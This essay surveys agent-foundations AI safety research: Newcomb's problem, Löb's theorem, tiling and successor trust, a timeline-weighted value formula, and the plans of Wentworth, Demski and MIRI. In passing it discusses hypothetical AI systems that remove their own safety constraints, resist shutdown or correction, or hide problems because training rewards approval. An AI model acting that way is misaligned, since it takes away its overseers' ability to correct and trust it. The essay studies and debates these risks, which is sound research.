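# Agent-Foundations Research and Its Bets on Long Timelines and New Kinds of AI

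## What agent-foundations research is, and what its payoff depends on

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents are, how they reason and decide, and when they keep their goals after being changed. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions for their results, such as a person, a chess program, or perhaps a future AI system that runs a company. Most of the work is mathematics and close analysis of thought experiments. Researchers hope the results will let others build AI systems that stay safe after they become more capable than their designers.

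The name "agent foundations" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) laid out MIRI's research programme. MIRI chose that title only in 2016, to distinguish the programme from another it meant to run in parallel, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). People have since used the term more loosely. In the online discussion *what are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*, the person asking distinguishes a narrow sense, the problems listed in MIRI's agenda, from a broad one, any research that seeks a basic understanding of how agency works. The broad sense is more useful now that people outside MIRI do much of the work.

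### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory asks which of the available actions is the rational one. Its most disputed puzzle is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that she would leave the transparent one behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lays out the four possible results:

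| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, the second row is better by $1,000. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it brings about, and by that standard she should take both boxes, because nothing she does now can change whether they are full or empty. Evidential decision theory judges an action by how good the news would be that one had taken it, and by that standard she should take only one. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The expected payoff is then $990,000 given that she takes one box, and $11,000 given that she takes both. With these sums, the two theories disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

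The puzzle bears on AI because a program is much easier to predict than a person. Anyone who has its code and knows its inputs can run a copy and see what it does. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus, and proposes to settle the matter by asking how the predictor works. If the predictor relies on statistical patterns among people, as a real one could, Neal holds that taking both boxes is right. A predictor with near-perfect accuracy would have to simulate the person's thoughts, and then the person could not know whether they were the original or the simulation. Because the simulation's choice would decide what went into the box, even causal decision theory would then favour taking one. Neal considers simulating a human this way far-fetched, but running a copy of a program is routine.

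Yudkowsky and Soares also favor taking one box, but for a different reason. In their theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. A competent predictor has a model of that function, so her prediction matches the agent's choice for the same reason that two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same sum. The theory differs from evidential decision theory on another standard puzzle, in which an arterial lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential reasoner abstains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, while a functional reasoner smokes because the lesion contains no model of anyone's decision.

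This proposal leaves much open, including what counts as the same function. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it covers the same algorithm in another programming language, or an opponent who matches the agent's choice only 98% of the time. It is also unclear how a deterministic program can reason about what would happen if it did something it will not do. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use a toy case to show how badly an obvious method can fail. A program can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and only the money matters. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof of one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

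One statement the program could try to prove is "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If this statement had a proof, the program would find it and take the five. The statement would then be true, because the program wouldn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" with a false condition counts as true. By Löb's theorem, a result from mathematical logic, a statement can be proved whenever one can prove that it would be true if it had a proof. So the proof exists, and a program that searches for long enough takes the five.

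### Trusting a successor

The same difficulty arises if an AI system can build a successor smarter than itself, or rewrite its own code to become smarter. The successor may not keep the original system's goals, or a rule such as never resisting shutdown. The original system cannot check this by working out what the successor would do in every situation, because a system able to do that would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the "Vingean principle", after Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to foresee the behaviour of minds smarter than one's own. Trust in the successor has to rest on something more general than a forecast of its actions. In a grant request on the funding site Manifund, former MIRI researcher Abram Demski compares this to trusting a modern chess program to win without knowing which moves it will play.

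The problem of tiling is to determine when an agent that changes itself or builds a successor will preserve a given property, such as a safety property. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes the problem precise by dividing an agent's life into moments, each with a single decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it does not prefer to modify the later one when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments trust later ones with respect to modifications that could violate those properties, in which case the properties repeat through time like tiles across a floor.

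Newcomb's problem is an example of this failure. A causal decision theorist might learn on Monday that the predictor will examine her on Tuesday and offer her the boxes on Wednesday. On Wednesday she would take both boxes, but on Monday she would choose to bind herself to taking one, because doing so before the examination causes the predictor to fill the box. An AI system built on causal decision theory would rewrite itself into something else for the same reason. Demski and colleagues describe this by saying that the theory does not tile. A safety argument that relied on the system continuing to use the theory would no longer hold after the first rewrite.

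Testing each new version is not a substitute for the mathematics, because small risks accumulate. If every rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goals, a billion rewrites carry a chance of about 63%. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) therefore studies agents that approve a change only when they can prove something about it, since a proof is as reliable as its axioms no matter how many changes are made. Löb's theorem is again an obstacle. Such an agent would naturally trust its successor's reasoning because it is the same as its own, which it takes to be sound. But a formal system that could prove "whatever I prove is true" about every statement would, by Löb's theorem, prove every statement, including false ones. The paper gives partial ways around the obstacle for agents that reason in pure logic, and leaves open the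 case of agents that reason with probabilities.

Demski and colleagues take up that case, where the obstacle does not arise in the same form. They study updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned which situation it was in. One version chooses a complete plan for all situations in a single computation. They prove that an agent using this version never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. The proof is short and avoids the difficulty raised by the Vingean principle, because an agent that has fixed all its later choices in advance has no unpredictable successor to trust. A more realistic version decides one situation at a time. Their first proof for that version also assumes that the agent falls into no traps when coordinating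 with itself. They acknowledge that this is close to assuming the conclusion, and go on to try weaker assumptions. Research so far has stated the problem precisely but solved it only for idealised cases.

### Other strands, and the contrast with prosaic alignment

Logical uncertainty is doubt that more thinking could remove without any new observation, such as doubt about an unproved conjecture. Soares and Fallenstein describe a reasoner who knows every part of a Rube Goldberg machine but cannot tell where its ball will come out. Standard probability theory, by contrast, assumes that anyone who knows the machine knows the result.

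Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and so cannot model it in full. AIXI, the best-known formal model of a perfect learner, is separate from its world, like a person playing a video game. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that several suspected failures do occur when a variant of AIXI is part of its world.

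Researchers who work on abstraction study how descriptions of the same world at different levels fit together. For example, if an AI system were told to make diamonds, with "diamond" defined in terms of atoms, but its model of the world were written in quantum physics, it would need some way to find the atoms in that model.

Agent-foundations research differs from prosaic alignment, which is work on making AI safe that assumes advanced AI will come from methods much like today's deep learning. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* lists as examples training a system on human preferences, having it imitate people, having systems debate one another, and iterated distillation and amplification (roughly, repeatedly training a system to copy what a slower process achieves with the system's own help). A prosaic researcher can try an idea on an existing model and learn within weeks that it does not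 work. A researcher working on tiling has no such practical test, though a failed proof provides some correction. However, theorems about agents are not stated in terms of transformers or gradient descent, so they do not automatically become obsolete when engineering methods change.

Agent-foundations research relies heavily on proofs, but not all of it aims to build provably safe AI. Some of the early work on self-modification leans toward that goal. *My research agenda in agent foundations* states that provable safety is not its aim, and uses proofs to understand how systems behave.

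### What the research bets on

A research programme is a bet on some future if most of its value lies in that future, even if its supporters expect a different one. Similarly, a household that buys a fire extinguisher thinks a fire is unlikely, but the extinguisher is useful almost only if there is one. In discussions of AI, a timeline is the time until AI matches or exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Someone may think a three-year timeline is much more likely than a fifteen-year one and still do research that helps mostly in the fifteen-year case, because in the three-year case it would arrive too late to matter.

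The bet on agent foundations succeeds only if the theory is ready in time, fits the systems that people build, and makes the difference between a bad outcome and a good one.

A theory is ready only once someone has turned it into a tool or design, and for tiling most of that work, known as the theory-practice gap, remains to be done. Demski and colleagues write that their theorems have "a long way to go" before they offer significant practical advice. In the Manifund request, Demski adds that such abstract research often takes decades to apply, while many people expect superintelligence within a few years. He did expect to spend part of his time applying his still incomplete understanding of tiling to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. When he wrote the request, he knew of nobody still working on tiling except himself and students he was about to take on. Slow progress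 has ended projects before. In an update from MIRI (2020), its director Nate Soares explained that MIRI was dropping a different line of research partly because alignment research has a deadline. By 2024 MIRI had also closed its agent-foundations team and turned to advocacy.

As early as 2013, a commenter named Jonah questioned the work's relevance in the online discussion of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, calling the case for it "highly conjunctive". He suggested that there might be ten billion comparably likely designs for a general AI, so a theory of one of them would almost certainly be a theory of the wrong one. He guessed that the first general AI would consist of many interacting specialised modules and have no mathematically defined goal. Yudkowsky replied that, by the same argument, sixty years of AI research could have produced no useful ideas because every program is different,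 whereas the ideas behind programs plainly carry over from one to the next.

Yudkowsky is right that ten billion designs do not need ten billion theories, just as each new bridge does not need its own mechanics. But that does not show that these particular ideas carry over to these particular systems. A tiling theorem about an agent that maximises expected utility applies to a trained neural network only if the network behaves enough like such an agent, and a general point about how mathematics works cannot establish that.

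The third condition has two parts. First, AI systems must cause harm if the theory is not developed. If ordinary engineering would have made them safe anyway, the theory is still good science, but it prevented no harm. Second, the theory must be what prevents the harm, so it has to address the actual cause of failure, and the people who build the systems have to use it. Soares and Fallenstein think the first part is likely enough to act on. They expect that engineers could reach superhuman AI with heuristics that nobody quite understands, and that nobody could then align the result. They concede that early work "may turn out to be irrelevant", but judge the risk of making no preparation to be larger.

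A change of paradigm, meaning a change in the basic method by which people build AI systems, could make agent-foundations research more valuable in two ways. First, the theory might fit the new systems better. A successor to deep learning might have explicit goals and an explicit method of choosing, and so be more like the agents in the theorems, though it might also be less like them. Second, even if the fit stayed the same, other approaches could become less useful. Prosaic alignment accumulates experimental results on today's models, and some of those results may not carry over to systems that work differently. Safety researchers would then have fewer reliable methods for the new systems, and a theory that did not depend on the old engineering would more often determine the outcome.

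### Putting numbers on the bet

The conditions can go into one formula, with the possible futures divided into scenarios:

value = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × r × f × d

Here r is how much the programme raises the chance that a theory is ready in time, compared with not having the programme. The programme therefore gets no credit for a theory that others would have finished anyway, which is one reason r need not keep growing with the time available. The chance that a ready theory fits the systems people build is f, and the chance that a theory which is ready and fits makes the difference is d. The factors can be multiplied because each assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The product r × f × d is the programme's leverage in a scenario, which is how much the programme changes the outcome if that scenario comes true.

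The following numbers are invented only to show how the formula behaves. "Short" means about three years or less. "Medium" can be read as up to about ten years, and "long" as anything beyond that.

| Timeline | P | r | f | d | Leverage (r × f × d) | Contribution (P × leverage) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0006 | 0.00036 | 3% |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.00300 | 24% |
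| Long | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.00900 | 73% |
| Total | 1.00 | | | | | 0.01236 | 100% |

On these figures, the programme lowers the chance of a bad outcome by about 1.24 percentage points, and 73% of that comes from the long scenario, which has a 15% chance. The short scenario is four times as likely, but leverage in the long one is a hundred times as great. Most of that gap is due to r, because three years are almost never enough. The rest is due to f, which rises with the timeline on the assumption that a new paradigm is more likely to appear given more time and that the theory would fit it better.

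The table keeps d at 0.2 in every scenario, so it leaves out the second benefit of a new paradigm, that it weakens the alternatives. Raising d to 0.3 in the long scenario alone would bring the total to about 0.0169 and the long scenario's share to 80%.

Estimating the overall chances of being ready, of fitting and of making the difference, then multiplying them, gives too low a figure here because the theory is both more likely to be ready and more likely to fit when timelines are long. With the numbers above, the probability-weighted averages are 0.1185 for r, 0.37 for f and 0.2 for d. Their product is about 0.0088, which is 29% too low because averaging each factor separately ignores the correlation between r and f. If fit were instead most likely when timelines were short, this method would give too high a figure. So the argument that the theory will probably be too late and probably will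 not fit, and that the chance of both going well is therefore negligible, can understate the value even if both premises are true. Anyone making this argument has to say whether lateness and poor fit tend to occur together.

The example does not rely on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake. A 15% chance is only slightly less than the chance of rolling a six with one die, and the formula omits the size of the stake because it is the same for any attempt to avert the same catastrophe and so cancels when they are compared. In 2013, Jonah raised the possibility that sums like this could use a tiny probability and an enormous stake to justify anything, and Yudkowsky answered that he rejected all such arguments in practice.

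Whether the bet is worth making depends on that comparison, because a gain of one percentage point could be more or less than the same people would have achieved with other work. *My research agenda in agent foundations* takes the view that one more person would do more good by helping to slow the development and deployment of AI than by joining the field. The researcher works in the field anyway, partly because they are best at theory.

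## The view that theory must come before engineering

Some researchers reject the comparison with other safety work because they think that work will fail without the theory. In their view, people who do not understand what agents are cannot make a superhuman agent safe, however much they test it. If they are right, d, the chance that a ready and fitting theory makes the difference, is much higher than the 0.2 in the worked example.

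*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) collects the arguments for this research, using an older MIRI name for it, "highly reliable agent designs". The most modest argument is that the research is useful. Wei Dai, for example, has defended decision theory as a help in understanding failures that come from flawed decision procedures. This argument is easy to accept but gives no reason to choose this research over another kind. According to the ambitious arguments, nobody can make superhuman AI safe without this research. These arguments differ in how they expect a theory to help: by guiding the design of a safe system, by supplying clear concepts, or by helping people foresee failures that would be too harmful to learn from by trial and error.

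### What a theory would be for

In MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein argue for theory as a design method. Before anyone trusts a powerful system, they want an exact statement of the problem it is meant to solve and an explanation of why that system solves it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but people can work on the problem statement now.

Soares and Fallenstein want to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon did for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to lay out the tree of all possible moves and replies and work backwards from the finished games. The full tree is far too large to build, but it defines what a good move is, so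 programmers can judge a practical shortcut by how well it approximates the ideal.

Chess is a favourable example, because its rules are fixed and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Rice and Manheim report that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects theories of rationality to remain too imprecise to support several further layers of engineering. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out that AIXI is already an exact theory of ideal learning but does not seem to have been applicable to real systems. Adoption is another problem, because a theory good enough to build one safe agent from the ground up is worth little if companies build something else. Rice and Manheim therefore distinguish this kind of theory from one that could predict the behaviour of any agent, including one that nobody designed in detail. Such a theory would still help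 if companies ignored its creators' designs, but it is much harder to find.

MIRI's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues for theory as a source of clear concepts. It is set in a world with aeroplanes but without calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso expects pilots to reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and steering as they go. Beth's institute studies how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody is going to fire a spaceship out of a cannon. Beth agrees, but she works on the cannonball because anyone able to land on the Moon would find the problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. Her institute calls it the "tiling positions" problem, a reference to MIRI's work on tiling.

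Beth thinks the present chance of hitting the Moon is about zero and wants to raise it, though she does not expect mathematical certainty about a real rocket. This kind of research is called deconfusion, and it aims to replace vague concepts with ones clear enough to reason with. Demski has said that he doubts there is one true theory of rationality to discover, and that he works on agent foundations because safety seems fairly hopeless while people are so confused about agency. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the concepts have to come first even if machines later do much of the work, because someone who knows probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to it, while someone who does not can only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are" and cannot check the answer.

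The dialogue is persuasive partly because its readers know orbital mechanics and can see that Beth is right. Nobody knows yet whether making AI safe, like reaching the Moon, requires the theory first. And if we do need clearer concepts of agency, they might come from outside agent-foundations research. Rice and Manheim cite Richard Ngo's point that machine learning experiments also reduce confusion, and research in cognitive psychology might too.

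Pilots also have less need to calculate their course in advance if they can correct it on the way, as Alfonso suggests. Beth replies that steering fins may stop working at great height, so a rocket on a bad course could not turn around. When Alfonso asks why, she puts off answering.

### Failures that testing would miss

Soares and Fallenstein offer a reason to distrust testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by random variation and selection, to try to design an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a system that behaves well in tests may behave quite differently in the world, and that people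 need to understand why it should behave well.

A theorem about the oscillator would have covered only what the mathematician put into the model, and the mathematician would probably have left out the neighbouring computers too. A theory can help against such surprises only if it covers embedded agents, which can use anything around them. Proofs about idealised agents therefore provide less protection than they seem to.

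MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced a fuller account of the motives behind the research, by Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher. Taylor distinguishes the reasoning that a system's designers understand from the reasoning that arises inside it. In AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, designers wrote the search procedure and the training method, but nobody wrote whatever reasoning the trained network uses to suggest moves. Her argument concerns "consequentialist" reasoning, which means choosing actions by predicting their results. It goes roughly as follows:

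1. The first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of history will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. Ordinary AI development will not put that ability in the part of the system that designers understand.
3. The ability will therefore arise in a part that they do not understand.
4. An ability that arises there will come with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
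5. The first such systems will therefore work against human interests and cause a catastrophe.

Nate Soares, commenting on the account, said that he would worry less if designers had to understand good reasoning to build a highly capable system. Anyone who could build a dangerous system would then have much of the knowledge needed to make it safe. His worry, as in the 2014 agenda, is that designers need that understanding to make a system safe, but can make it powerful without it. This is the main point of the necessity argument. A company that builds very capable AI by methods it does not understand therefore does what Soares feared, and does not refute the argument.

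Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor led to the account, doubted step 1 most. He thought the first systems able to change history might reason well about consequences only within limited domains, as AlphaGo did about Go. He was also unsure whether selection during training pushes goals towards something reasonable, which would weaken step 4.

Even someone who accepts all five steps need not conclude that theory is the answer. Taylor lists several responses. People could use limited AI tools and do the consequentialist reasoning themselves. They could hope that the part they understand stays in control. They could learn to align a system whose reasoning is messy and hidden, which was Paul Christiano's programme. Or they could discover the core of good reasoning and build AI around it, which was MIRI's. Taylor adds that the decision to look for that core through decision theory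 and similar topics rests mostly on intuitions that are hard to argue for explicitly. So the account gives a reason to fear AI that nobody understands, but it doesn't show that theory is necessary unless the other responses can be ruled out.

### Wentworth's plan

The most fully developed version of the view comes from John Wentworth, a researcher who publishes a post called *The Plan* around the end of each year. In 2021 he proposed to clear up the basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. By 2023 he had changed the second step, and hoped instead to understand an AI's internal concepts well enough to find a good goal among them, then point the AI's own search for solutions at that goal (Wentworth, 2023).

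Other researchers would answer that they can improve safety methods by trial and error. Wentworth replies that this works only if people can tell whether an attempt has brought them closer to their goal. For example, a company that tests endless changes to its website will not become profitable if it measures the wrong thing, and engineers who keep extending the range of gliders will not reach the Moon.

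He also compares the problem to getting from medieval castles to skyscrapers, which required advances in materials and structural engineering. Someone who wanted the tallest possible building should therefore spend most of their time improving metals and testing beams and columns under controlled loads, and think about towers only near the end. Height would be a poor measure of their progress, because building a slightly taller stone tower does not bring anyone much closer to a steel frame.

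Wentworth therefore favours experiments that test the understanding rather than the finished product, so his disagreement with prosaic researchers is narrower than it first appears. They could say that their experiments on today's models also test understanding. He would answer that nobody yet knows which measurements on today's models will still be meaningful for later ones. His example is the move from a model that simply continues a text to a much larger one that in effect simulates a society of people talking to each other. The relationship between the text and the system's effects on the world changes a great deal, so a correct finding about the earlier model might have little relevance to the later one.

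Wentworth thinks good measures exist because information theory has already supplied one, mutual information. Suppose engineers want to stop a secure device from leaking its internal signals by radio. If they only ensure that the radio noise has zero correlation with the signals, an adversary may still recover the signals from more complicated statistics. If they ensure zero mutual information instead, no analysis of the radio noise can recover anything about the signals, though the device might still leak through its power supply, which the model leaves out. For example, let a signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the device leak X². The correlation between X and X² is zero, yet anyone who sees X² knows whether X was 0, which gives away about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of information in X. Wentworth wants measures for "goal" or "human values" that hold up under pressure as mutual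 information does.

Most of the research is about abstraction. The main example in *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) is a box of gas. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion until almost all that can be predicted is what follows from a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to summarise the gas in the same way. If many concepts are like this, an AI's concepts may match human ones, and a theory could show how to find them inside it. Wentworth chose the topic because many different safety plans get stuck on it, so the work might be useful even if his own plan fails. Choosing such a topic is a sensible way to raise f, the chance that the theory fits, when nobody knows what kind of system will be built.

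### The switching rule and the calendar

Soares and Fallenstein expected their research to help whether superhuman AI arrived in ten years or a hundred. In 2021 Wentworth's median estimate was 10 to 15 years, and he gave his plan better than even odds of working in time. He said he would consider a big change of strategy only once about 18 to 24 months remained. He did not expect to finish the theory if he had only two years, but he thought even partial progress on it was worth far more than anything else he could do. He therefore thought it best to reduce confusion for as long as possible and then build something from whatever he understood. He expected the building to take less than a year and added a margin for mistakes. One reader warned that the margin also had to cover testing by adversaries, integrating the method into a real system and persuading its builders to use the method.

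Wentworth was also optimistic because he thought MIRI had been slow for avoidable reasons. He thought it had asked how to build an AI with certain guarantees when it should have studied agents in general, including bacteria, cats and markets. But MIRI's Scott Garrabrant thought the two aims were so close that MIRI's lack of progress should discourage Wentworth at least half as much as if MIRI had spent those years on Wentworth's question. He added that this was not very discouraging, since MIRI had averaged only about four researchers on this work over the decade.

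At the end of 2022, Wentworth's work seemed to be on schedule. He had privately estimated that it would take eight years, about three for the core theory and five for crossing the theory-practice gap. After one year, he estimated that seven remained, which meant finishing in about 2029, before the earliest date in his forecast. He also gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks, which would bring many more people to the problem.

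By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would settle on a shared approach and speed up. He put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. A quick attempt to turn the theory into an image editor had failed after three or four months. He and his collaborator David Lorell estimated that they needed to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. Wentworth thought this was possible because he believed working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive.

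His forecast had also split in two. It depended on whether the new reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, would lead to AI that could improve itself across the board. If not, he expected to wait about ten years. If so, he expected such AI in two to three years. Applying the 2021 rule to these forecasts gives the following dates:

| Forecast | Expected arrival | When to change strategy |
|---|---|---|
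| End of 2021: 10 to 15 years | 2031 to 2036 | End of 2029 to mid-2035 |
| End of 2024, slower case: about 10 years | About 2034 | End of 2032 to mid-2033 |
| End of 2024, faster case: 2 to 3 years | End of 2026 to end of 2027 | End of 2024 to mid-2026 |

In the faster case, the time to switch began as he was writing and ended by mid-2026. At the end of 2025, most of the way through that period, Wentworth wrote that he and Lorell would mostly keep working on foundations "until very late in the game". They were mainly searching for the next foothold in the theory of abstraction, which he described as wide open and very exploratory.

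This is consistent with his own rule, because in 2024 he thought the slower case more likely, and in that case the switch is years away. But the rule was written for a single forecast and does not work well with two. Someone who follows the median will ignore the faster case as long as its probability is below 50%. If it is 40%, they have a 40% chance of still working on foundations when the time to apply them runs out.

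Wentworth wrote in 2024 that, if the slower case was true, an AI winter, a period of lost interest and funding, was likely within a year or so. None has come, which is evidence against the slower case. Suppose, for illustration, that he gave the slower case 60% and thought a winter 70% likely within it, with no chance of one in the faster case. The absence of a winter would then lower the probability of the slower case to about 31%, and under the rule he would switch. A reader of the 2025 post suggested a middle possibility, in which progress continues but self-improving AI is still about five years away. That would delay the switch until about 2029.

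The 2025 post gives no new timeline, and "very late" could still mean 18 months. But Wentworth's reason for staying in foundations research has changed. He now writes that if time is short, people will have to hand some of the research to AI, and that the main limit will probably be whether they understand the subject well enough to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. On this view, a short timeline is a weaker reason to leave the field.

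The rule also assumes that a year or two is enough to make something useful from an unfinished theory. Wentworth estimated in 2022 that closing the gap between theory and practice would take five years, so whatever he built in two would be much cruder than the plan intended. That weakens the case for switching late, since there may be little to switch to, but it also weakens the case for staying with theory that nobody will have time to apply.

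### Demski's case for tiling

Abram Demski bases his case on trust. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he treats tiling as part of the wider question of when one intelligence can trust another. In the Manifund request, he calls it perhaps the best-motivated approach to theoretical AI safety and gives four reasons for it.

The first reason to study tiling is that AI systems should want to keep their own safety properties. If a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its developers are in effect working against it and must make sure it never gets the chance. Demski thinks this matters even if nobody plans to let the system modify itself. The second reason is that people need to know when they can justifiably trust an AI. The third concerns corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. A system that has no incentive to interfere with its own later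 decisions might, for similar reasons, have no incentive to interfere with human ones. Finally, requiring tiling rules out many theories of rational choice, and Demski hopes the remaining theories could improve human decisions, including decisions about AI.

The argument is weakest where it moves from machines trusting machines to people trusting machines. Demski says he can imagine someone completely solving tiling under logical uncertainty without offering much insight into how people can trust AI. That work mostly covers an AI whose values are already fixed exactly, but people do not fully know their own values, disagree with one another, and may not describe the world in the terms an AI uses. Demski wants to extend the theory to each of these cases, but calls his ideas about the last one murky and speculative. The clearest open problems are therefore the ones furthest from helping people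 trust AI, which is the reason most people would have for funding the research.

Wentworth and Demski disagree about what makes tiling hard. Wentworth sees it as a natural starting point for a theory of evolution, in which things copy themselves with small changes. He wants a procedure that could examine a simulated world and find anything in it that reliably copies itself, as a bacterium does. He thinks roughly 80% of that problem is defining what counts as a copy, which makes it a problem about abstraction. Demski has said that trust, not copying, is the central difficulty. He means the problem behind the Vingean principle, which is how to trust something too intelligent to predict in detail. A good theory of abstraction would solve much of Demski's problem if Wentworth is right, but even a completely successful one could leave the question of trust open if Demski is right.

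### Technologies that worked before their theory

Many technologies worked before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot began the theory of heat engines in 1824, and Carnot had working engines to study. Soares and Fallenstein accept that application has often come before theory. In the online discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, an early reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safe machine intelligence before advanced machine intelligence existed. The reader expected safety and capability to develop together, and considered even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

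Wentworth answered in 2025 that engineering usually works well in exactly those fields that already have a sound theory, and that trial and error without one rarely gets far. This is too strong as history, because engineering can come before theory and help produce it. Wentworth himself had written in 2021 that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors.

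A better answer is that early engineers could learn from their mistakes. When a boiler exploded, it killed the people nearby, but others could see what had happened and build a stronger one. Soares and Fallenstein limit their claim to applications where mistakes can cost lives, and the argument is strongest where a single mistake could prevent people from learning and trying again. A superhuman AI with the wrong goals might stop anyone from shutting it down or building a corrected version.

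Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that if people can make AI safe by trying designs and fixing what goes wrong, humanity probably survives. Most of the danger therefore lies in futures where that process fails, so people who want to reduce the danger should work on those futures. The process can fail through a sudden disaster, but it can also fail because problems stay hidden. Wentworth thinks that training an AI on human approval makes hidden problems worse, because it rewards the AI for behaviour that seems good to the people judging it.

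Wentworth is saying that d in the earlier formula is near zero where trial and error works and high where it does not. He is right about the first case, but the second does not follow, because where trial and error fails, theory might fail as well, or something else might help more. One critic also objected that he sets up a false choice between trial and error working and failing. It could fix some problems and miss others, and better tools for finding hidden problems could make it work in some futures where it would otherwise fail.

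Another reader pointed out that people confuse the claim that they must get alignment right on the first attempt that matters with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from earlier attempts. The first can be true even if the second is false. For example, NASA's first six Ranger probes failed before Ranger 7 sent back close-up pictures of the Moon in 1964. The engineers already knew Newton's laws, which Beth would insist were necessary, but they also needed these tests, and they could risk failure because nobody was aboard. The first attempt to land astronauts, in 1969, succeeded.

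The case for putting theory first therefore depends on how closely the AI systems that people can safely experiment on resemble the first one whose failure they could not undo. If they are similar enough, careful practice may be enough. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers one way this could happen, where developers start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and work step by step towards one that always does. Its author takes the idea seriously but thinks trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

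If future AI systems poorly resemble today's, experiments on today's systems will mislead, and researchers will need some way to predict which lessons carry over. The obvious candidate is a theory. A short timeline would then make success less likely without making those experiments any more useful, so people who hold this view have a reason to seek more time as well as to develop the theory.

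## The view that time has run out: MIRI's move from research to advocacy

Since 2023 MIRI has spent most of its effort advocating for more time, and in 2024 it closed the team that was developing agent-foundations theory. Its leaders still thought that nobody could make superhuman AI safe without understanding it far better than anyone does now, but they no longer expected anyone to reach that understanding in time.

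### From agent foundations to a new kind of AI

MIRI had changed course several times before. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would come with better morals. He concluded that this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities interested in preventing human extinction and in reasoning well. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI dates its focus on agent foundations from 2013, when it also set out to help the young field of alignment get a good start outside MIRI.

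Because MIRI was a small organisation, focusing on research meant doing less advocacy. It had sold the Singularity Summit, an annual event that was growing in popularity. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced the end of the agent-foundations team. A commenter on the newsletter thought that keeping the Summit might have given MIRI a good deal of influence, and asked for a post-mortem on the 2013 decision.

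In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme with more engineering. A 2018 statement that MIRI quoted in 2020 described a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and for parts of thinking that people could clearly recognise as thinking. Soares later explained that he had wanted a practical basis for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the method that trains a neural network by making many small adjustments to reduce its errors.

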